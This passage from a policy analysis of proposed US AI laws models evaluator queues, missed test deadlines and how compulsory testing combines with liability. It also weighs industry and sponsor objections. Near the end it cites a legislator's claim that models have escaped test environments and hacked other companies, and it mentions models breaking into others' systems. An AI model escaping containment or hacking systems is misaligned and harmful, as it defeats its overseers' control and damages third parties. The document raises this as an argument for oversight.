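Models have to wait when several happen to arrive close together. If three arrive in one week, the third waits while the other two are tested, even if the testing team was idle in the weeks before. Adding a second team greatly shortens the wait. The table also shows the effect of developers submitting a fifth more models.

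| Teams | Models per 30 days | Share of time each team is busy | Average time to a result | Models that take more than 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 80 percent | 60 days | 61 percent |
| 1 | 2.4 | 96 percent | 300 days | 90 percent |
| 2 | 2 | 40 percent | 14 days | 12 percent |
| 2 | 2.4 | 48 percent | 16 days | 14 percent |

A second team would be worth the money, but Congress would have to accept that both teams will be idle more than half the time, which looks like waste in a budget hearing. At 20 people and $250,000 each, the extra team costs $5 million a year. A new model that adds $1 billion a year to a developer's revenue brings in $2.7 million a day, so sparing one such model a two-day delay would roughly cover the cost. The second team saves an average of 46 days on every model.

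SAFE's evaluators would each work inside one company, which uses staff less efficiently than a shared pool. If five developers submitted models at the same combined rate of two every 30 days, it would take five separate teams to match the 14-day average of two shared teams. Embedded evaluators could make up for this by getting to know a model during training and finishing sooner.

Better scheduling would help any of these systems. If a model arrived exactly every 15 days and every test took exactly 12 days, a single team would never have a queue. No law can make AI development that regular, but requiring developers to book a test a month or two ahead would remove some of the randomness, as would starting the tests on an unfinished version of the model.

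### What happens when the evaluator misses a deadline

OpenAI would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed a legal deadline, even if the cause was a lack of staff or computing power. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that this makes the requirement weakest when CAISI is most overloaded. With a 30-day deadline and one team, most models in the example above would still be waiting or under test when time ran out. The share would be somewhat lower than 61 percent, because each released model could leave the queue and make room for others. The models released this way wouldn't necessarily be the safest, because a model with worrying results would tend to need more tests, making its testing more likely to run past the deadline.

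The institute suggests matching CAISI's funding to the number of models, or replacing automatic release with a limited extension. In the example, a 15-day extension would reduce the share of unfinished tests from 12 percent to 4 percent with two teams, and from 61 percent to 47 percent with one. An extension therefore works well only if CAISI has adequate staff.

A deadline that ends in a ban would be worse for developers, since the government could block a model by doing nothing. One compromise would be to allow release after the extension only if the model had passed a short set of tests for the most serious dangers. Evaluators could run those tests first, and developers would know that a queue could not block a model indefinitely.

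### Why testing works better with liability

Even a fast and well-funded test would not be enough on its own. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by the economists João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, models developers who create new algorithms without knowing how much harm these might do to other people. In the model, neither requiring a regulator's approval nor requiring tests produced the best outcome for society. Combining compulsory tests with liability for harm came close when testing was cheap, even though a company can't pay more in damages than it owns.

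The following example uses invented numbers and is much simpler than their model. A developer can build one of three AI models. Model A is worth $100 million to the developer and harms nobody. Model B is worth $120 million but is certain to cause $40 million of harm to others. Model C is worth $110 million and has a 10 percent chance of causing a $5 billion disaster. A court could recover at most $50 million from the developer, because the rest of its money has gone to investors. The test costs nothing and always detects a dangerous version of C. The table shows the developer's expected gain from each model, in millions of dollars.

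| Rule | A | B | C | Developer builds | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 120 | 110 | B | 80 |
| Testing alone | 100 | 120 | 99 | B | 80 |
| Liability alone | 100 | 80 | 105 | C | −390 |
| Testing and liability | 100 | 80 | 99 | A | 100 |

Testing alone fails because it comes too late to affect what the developer chooses to build. Once B exists, a sensible regulator allows its release because its benefits exceed its harm. Society would have been better off with A, but the developer had no reason to build it.

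Liability alone gives the developer that reason for ordinary harm and makes B unattractive, but it fails for disasters. The developer's expected payment for C is only $5 million, a tenth of the $50 million it could lose, while everyone else's expected loss is hundreds of millions. Testing blocks the version of C that would cause the disaster, and together the two rules lead the developer to build A.

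The result depends on good tests. If evaluators missed half of the dangerous versions of C, the developer would expect to gain $102 million from C even under both rules, and would choose it over A. Expensive tests would also weaken the case, but the estimates above suggest that cost is a smaller problem than accuracy.

Of the three bills, SAFE comes closest to this combination, pairing government tests with liability for unintended actions a model takes against third parties, such as breaking into another company's systems. That description does not clearly cover a criminal's deliberate use of the model. FRONTIER's July text sets a standard much like the regulator's in the example, under which a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The standard counts only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion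 in damage, so model B would pass easily. OpenAI would preserve liability for "severe harms", but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that its proposal does not define the term or specify how careful a developer must be.

Small fines are a poor replacement for liability. The June draft behind FRONTIER set a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A developer whose new model earns $2.7 million a day would lose more by delaying its release for a day than by paying that fine.

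### Objections and the sponsors' replies

NetChoice, a technology industry group, attacked the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime". Its policy director, Patrick Hedger, said the audits and data-sharing could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records at risk. FRONTIER's July text partly addresses this by requiring regulators to protect trade secrets and set up a secure way to submit reports. The concern is still reasonable, since a verifier with three competing developers as clients would learn a great deal about each of them. It applies less to entrepreneurs in general, because under the July bill verifiers would assess only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years.

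The sponsors mainly respond to complaints about the burden by saying that few companies would bear it. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican who backed the July bill, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte told the same outlet that the rules should keep pace with the technology "without undermining American innovation". Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor of SAFE, argues that her bill would give companies clear rules and an outside check on their work.

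This reply is convincing for ordinary startups but less so for the few that hope to reach the frontier. The Institute for Security and Technology describes compulsory audits and tests as a "tollbooth" that a startup meets when it tries to join the leading developers, and says the effect depends on where the threshold is and who pays. Under FRONTIER's July text, the most expensive requirements would apply much later in a startup's growth. A licensing bill such as MONITOR could impose them at the outset, depending on its threshold, and the startup would also have to survive without revenue while it waited for a license.

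David Sacks's warning about a threshold of 10^25 operations has little force against the July FRONTIER text, which uses ten times that figure and adds the spending test. Open-source developers have a better complaint, because SAFE's liability rule could revive their objection to SB 1047 about copies that a developer can't control. A company that might have to pay for harm done by a downloaded copy after strangers had altered it would have a strong reason to keep its weights private. SAFE could limit liability to copies that the developer runs itself, as SB 1047 did with the shutdown duty, but then nobody would compensate people harmed by downloaded copies.

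Supporters of testing also have objections. Roll Call reported that one safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Check Before Launch*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, argues for compulsory vetting and accepts either CAISI or private verifiers to do it. Jacobs makes the same case, saying that "no industry gets to police itself", and cites models that have escaped test environments and hacked other companies. Her co-sponsor Don Beyer says they are still seeking comments on the text, so the treatment of open-weight models and the deadlines could change before they introduce it.
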